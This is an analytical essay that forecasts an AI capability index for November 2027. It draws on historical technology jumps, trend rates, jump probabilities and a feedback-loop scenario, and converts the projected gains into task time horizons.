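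AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. In fewer than forty trends, chosen partly because they seemed likely to contain jumps, it found ten events that each advanced a measure by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. They include the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor that worked at far higher temperatures than any before it. These jumps are much too large to serve as a base rate for AI's stages. Reasoning models arrived with a jump worth roughly 5 to 15 months of earlier progress, and AI Impacts ignored jumps worth less than ten years. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would add 140 points to Epoch's index.

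The index's own history is more useful, though very short. Between GPT-4's release and November 2026, a period of 3.7 years, reasoning models caused one clear jump. The larger models of 2026 may have caused a second. If jumps arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next 12 months is

1 − e^(−n / 3.7)

where n is the number of past jumps. That is 24% for one and 42% for two. Counting GPT-4 as a third would raise it to 56%, but a period that starts with a jump makes jumps look too common. A one-in-three chance is a reasonable middle value.

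### The index in November 2027

The simplest forecast adds 14 points, the yearly gain for reasoning models through 2025, to the current record of 174, which gives 188 for November 2027. METR's recent rate for Anthropic, 29 points a year, gives 203. A jump of 7 points, about the size of the gap between reasoning models and others in late 2024, would raise these forecasts to 195 and 210.

Adding METR's 29 points to Epoch's record mixes two scales, however, because METR used Anthropic's version of the index. Before October 2025 the two versions rose at similar rates (15 points a year on Anthropic's, 14 on Epoch's), so a point meant roughly the same on both. They have agreed less well since then, especially on how far Mythos Preview stood above the trend. A safer method is to multiply Epoch's earlier rate of 14 points a year by METR's ratio for all developers, 1.4, which gives about 20 points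 a year.

| Pace over the next year | Points | No jump | With a 7-point jump | Average, at a one-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend for reasoning models | 14 | 188 | 195 | 190 |
| That trend, 1.4 times as fast | 20 | 194 | 201 | 196 |
| METR's recent rate for Anthropic | 29 | 203 | 210 | 205 |
| Feedback loop | 56 to 70 | 230 to 244 | 237 to 251 | 232 to 246 |

The last row uses the AI Futures model. Globaia reports that 2027 brings as much progress as about two earlier years if today's pace holds, and four to five in the model's runs with a feedback loop. At 14 points per earlier year, four to five years of progress is 56 to 70 points. The benchmarks in the index might well saturate before then.

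The second row is the best starting point because it covers every developer and agrees with the public record since GPT-5. The 1.4 may already include a jump from larger models, so adding the full average gain from another jump probably counts some of it twice. A fair central forecast is therefore about 195, with a plausible range of 188 to 205 if no feedback loop takes hold.

The forecast depends far more on the assumed pace of progress than on the jump. Raising the pace from 14 to 29 points a year adds 15 points to the forecast, and a feedback loop adds at least 27 more. A jump adds 7 points if it comes, and raising its chance from 24% to 42% adds only 1.3 points to the average forecast. Someone trying to improve this forecast should therefore spend most of their time on whether the 2026 speed-up will last, and little on guessing the next breakthrough.

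The difference is much larger in hours of work. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 points, a gain of 14 points multiplies it by about 7, and a gain of 29 points by about 56. Starting from a time horizon of one working week, the slow pace would lead to tasks of about seven weeks by November 2027, and the fast pace to tasks of more than a year. Time horizons on real work would probably be shorter in both cases.

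By May 2027 the record should be about 181 if it rises 14 points a year, 184 at 20 points a year, and between 188 and 189 at 29. Any one score is uncertain by about 3 points, so a result near 181 or 189 would help distinguish these rates, but one near 184 would not. A forecaster should also save a copy of the index when making the forecast, because a refit could move the record by as much as several months of progress.
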